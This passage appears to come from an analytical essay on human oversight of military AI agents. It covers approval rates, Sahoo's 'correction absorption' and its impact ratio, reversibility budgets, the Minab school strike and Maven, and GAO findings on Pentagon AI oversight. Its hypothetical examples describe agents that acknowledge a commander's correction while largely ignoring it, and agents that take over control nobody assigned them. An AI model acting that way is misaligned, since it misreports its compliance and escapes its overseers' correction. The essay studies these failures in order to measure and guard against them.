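A high approval rate is hard to interpret because it rises both when the system improves and when officers stop checking. Suppose an officer approves 970 of 1,000 proposals and never rejects a good one. The system may have made 30 bad proposals, all of which the officer caught, or 100, of which the officer approved 70. Richard and colleagues want units to record each rejection and the reason for it. Those records would show whether officers still use their power to refuse, but a unit would also have to examine some of the approved proposals, or plant bad ones, to tell the two cases apart.

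Approving nearly everything is not necessarily a failure. A commander with an excellent staff may sign nearly every product it submits, and frequent refusals would suggest a problem with the staff. But several people have usually argued over those products before they reach the commander. An agent's proposal may reach the officer before anyone has questioned it, in which case the officer's approval is the only human check.

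A system can also take over decisions that nobody asks an officer to approve. In another scenario from Richard and colleagues, a system reorders priorities across several levels of command as the situation develops. They define command as setting the intent and starting conditions, and control as adjusting those conditions as events unfold. The system is therefore exercising control, though no commander has deliberately given it that role.

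Suppose the agent changes the supply priorities so that ammunition for another unit comes before fuel for the ridge. It may have learned that the enemy has changed direction, or it may have misunderstood what the commander wanted. The commander sees the same change either way. Subordinate headquarters have started giving their units new tasks to match, so the longer the commander waits, the more disruptive it is to reverse the decision.

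The agent could attach its reasons to each change, which would help an officer who has time to compare them with other information. But Richard and colleagues cite research in which explanations sometimes made people rely too much on a system, particularly when the explanations only made its advice seem more plausible. For a few kinds of change, such as taking fuel from a unit in contact with the enemy, it would be safer for the agent to wait until an officer approves.

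### Corrections that an agent accepts but does not follow

An officer who rejects a proposal expects the agent to do something different. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, describes how a capable planner may instead fit the correction into its existing plan, so that its behaviour barely changes. Sahoo calls this correction absorption. For example, a commander might tell an agent to stop relying on a bridge. The agent acknowledges the order and sends two trucks by ferry, but still routes the other 18 over the bridge.

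Sahoo proposes measuring this with a correction impact ratio:

correction impact ratio = actual change in behaviour ÷ intended change in behaviour

In the truck example, the commander wanted 20 trucks to change route and two did, so the ratio is 0.1. A ratio of 1 means the correction worked completely. Sahoo would require at least 0.9 for large corrections and 0.6 for moderate ones before a force could use the system.

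The paper is conceptual and its numbers are illustrative. In its main example, eight surveillance drones are watching a river crossing when an enemy feeds them false sensor data about a valuable target. The commander tells them to disregard the target. One drone acknowledges the order but shifts only 40% of its sensor time away from the target. The control system then limits all the drones to reversible actions, and the commander resets that drone's beliefs about the target.

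Sahoo attributes that limit to the absorbed correction, but the scores in the example do not quite support this. The control system acts on the lowest of six scores and imposes the limit when that score falls below 0.6. The ignored order produced a score of 0.67, which by itself would have led only to closer monitoring. The lowest score, 0.58, came from a separate measure of how far the drones' beliefs differed from the operator's. With these thresholds, a drone could ignore more than half of an order and keep its freedom to act if its other scores stayed high.

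The ratio is also harder to calculate for a plan than for sensor time or trucks, because when a commander tells an agent to be more cautious, nobody can say exactly how much change the commander intended. Still, the ratio would give testers something to measure. According to Nichols, a national security memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons so that these systems "respect the chain of command". A tester could check part of that requirement by measuring how often an agent's behaviour changes as ordered.

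Like an AI agent, a staff officer may say yes to a correction and carry on as before. The commander can ask the officer to explain the new plan, or go to see whether the trucks have moved. The commander can also threaten punishment, which has no obvious equivalent for an agent. Watching what the agent does still works, though it takes time.

Another of Sahoo's proposals would limit how much an agent can do between approvals. Each action gets a score from 0 to 1 for how hard it is to undo. When the total reaches a limit the commander has set, the agent has to stop and ask. Drafting a timetable might score 0, reserving the bridge 0.2 and sending the convoy 0.8. With a limit of 1, the agent could do all three but would then need permission to continue.

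This addresses a gap in approval, since an officer may authorise ten small steps without noticing that together they commit the brigade to a plan. However, it depends on sensible scores. A message telling the division that the bridge is safe might look trivial, but other headquarters may act on it within minutes. Sahoo does not test the budget or the ratio on working agents.

### The strike on a school in Minab

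On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, weapons analysts identified fragments as parts of a US Tomahawk, a missile that Iran does not have. The strike is a severe test of human checks because US forces require several stages of review before attacking a target.

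The reported death tolls differ. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites Iranian state media for a count of 168 children and 14 teachers. The Iranian newspaper Kayhan's *پنتاگون در ساعات اول حمله میناب از نقش آمریکا آگاه بود* cites the Fars news agency for a total of 168 dead, about 120 of them pupils. Kayhan's figure for pupils is close to the Los Angeles Times' figure for children, so some outlets may have mistaken a total of 168 for the number of children.

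#### What officials have published

The main published finding comes from the UN fact-finding mission on Iran, which in September 2026 found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. According to the Los Angeles Times, the mission concluded that the US had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report is not binding. A White House spokeswoman responded that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

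The Pentagon has not published its own inquiry, which began in March. Officials told the Los Angeles Times in September that it had been nearly complete for several months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cited anonymous sources who said top officials intended to delay the report until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon responded that the investigation was continuing. The report had still not appeared when The Atlantic covered the subject in late November, according to Lebanon 24's *تقرير أميركي*.

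A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the Armed Services Committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. That deadline would not start as long as the Pentagon describes the investigation as unfinished.

#### What anonymous sources say went wrong

Almost everything known about the cause comes from anonymous sources. In March, ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had accepted responsibility. It based this on a New York Times story about a preliminary inquiry, and that story relied on people briefed on the inquiry. The US government had still not publicly accepted responsibility in September. Many outlets carried the account of the later investigation, but several were repeating the same Bloomberg report, so they do not confirm one another.

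The sources describe failures at several stages.

| Check | Reported failure | How authority was involved |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping target data up to date | US Central Command built the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data (ARY News) | The site stayed on file as a military facility |
| Reporting changes at the site | An analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but logged them in a system with no connection to the main database (Los Angeles Times) | The note may not have reached anyone who could remove the target |
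| Warnings to verify old intelligence again | Officials ignored repeated warnings for "expediency" (The New Arab, relaying CNN) | Someone waived the check, formally or in practice |
| Review by civilian-harm specialists | Nobody from these teams reviewed the site (Los Angeles Times) | The review was routine but not mandatory, so planners could omit it |

Plenty of evidence showed that the site had changed. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and a Revolutionary Guard base in one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground.

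The review process has traditionally included intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Any of them might have objected, but those working from the existing file would have read that the site was a Revolutionary Guard facility. A lawyer could correctly advise that such a facility was a lawful target without learning that the site had become a school. This would be a common-cause error, and another approval based on the same file would probably not have prevented it.

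The reported waiver is more troubling, because the warnings would have prompted someone to look beyond the file. According to The New Arab, CNN's three sources said that bypassing the warnings contributed directly to the strike. The published accounts do not make clear who decided to bypass them or whether the decision covered one target or the whole list. If it covered the whole list, a single decision removed this protection from every target with old data.

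US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and a defender of the decision could say that the operation needed surprise and that planners had no time to check everything. If a specialist needed ten minutes to look at recent images of each target, checking 1,000 would take one person about 167 hours, or four working weeks. Ten specialists could do it in about 17 hours each. According to the Los Angeles Times, cuts had reduced Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and officials had also decided not to involve these teams in planning.

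Ten minutes is only an assumption, and it is unclear whether a civilian-harm review would have raised doubts about the site. But such a review includes mapping a target's civilian surroundings, which gives the reviewer a source besides the old file. Planners could also have started with the targets whose data were oldest, and some of this work could have happened years before the war.

Minab therefore weakens A2, the premise that armed forces have the checks that civilian firms lacked, much as Minot did. The procedures existed and correct information was available, but people apparently skipped checks and the information did not inform the decision. But this is one disastrous failure, and nobody outside the military can tell how many other wrong targets the same process caught.

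#### The role of AI

Officials involved in the investigation told the Los Angeles Times that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on the AI in the Maven Smart System. Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes, and some staff expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

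These claims make it more plausible that AI contributed, but they do not prove it, because the inquiry is unpublished and the officials are anonymous. By the officials' account, the data that people fed into Maven already classified the school as a base, so the software did not introduce the error. The accounts also do not describe language-model agents planning the strike, and the Pentagon launched Agent Network only in June. If the officials are right, the staff made something like an omission error, because they relied on Maven to warn them.

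That explanation is hard to reconcile with CNN's account that warnings appeared and people ignored them. Both could be true if the warnings were in a different system from Maven, or if different people saw them. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work said it had already caught some. That could help if staff had no warning in February, but it would help much less if they had one and bypassed it, unless the software also stopped them from proceeding without a recorded waiver.

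A useful waiver record would name the person, the reason and the targets affected. It would also expire, so a decision made for the first day of a war would not stay in force for months. Richard and colleagues similarly recommend that, for agents, each risk that testing cannot resolve have a named owner and an expiry condition. Such a record doesn't stop a determined commander, but it lets others see the choice while there may still be time to object.

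### Oversight of the Pentagon's AI projects

Officers can stop an agent only if they learn that something is wrong. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined how the Pentagon oversees its AI. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI as of February, and those GAO examined included automatic target recognition and agents.

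KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* describes a GAO survey of officials from ten projects. Six had identified risks in operational use, four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The sample is small. Some projects were at an early stage, so those three systems may still be monitored, but officials who don't know whether monitoring will happen can't be relying on it as a safeguard.

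The principles come from a 2021 memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, pointed out that the memo is not a formal department instruction. A project manager may therefore be able to skip a recommended practice without asking for a waiver, as planners reportedly did with the civilian-harm review before Minab. If monitoring were mandatory, a project manager might still skip it, but someone would have to take responsibility for that decision.

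Military Times reports that 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April 2026. The Responsible AI Division, which supports this work, also had seven empty posts. A council with members from different parts of the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still had no charter setting out its duties. Officials from four of those parts said more cooperation could have eased problems they faced during the gap. At a hearing in May 2025, Representative Don Bacon, a Republican from Nebraska, complained of "too little clarity in who is responsible for what".

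The Pentagon agreed to write a charter and address the staffing problem. It had done neither by October 22, but GAO had published its findings only eight days earlier. More worryingly, officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while their office was being reorganised.

The Pentagon has also cut the office that oversees operational testing of weapons. A separate GAO review, described in Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, found that in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office's authorised civilian posts cut from 126 to 30, though staffing later partly recovered. The cuts affect more than AI, but they matter for Nichols's proposal because a commander who accepts the risk of using an agent needs test results to know how large that risk is.
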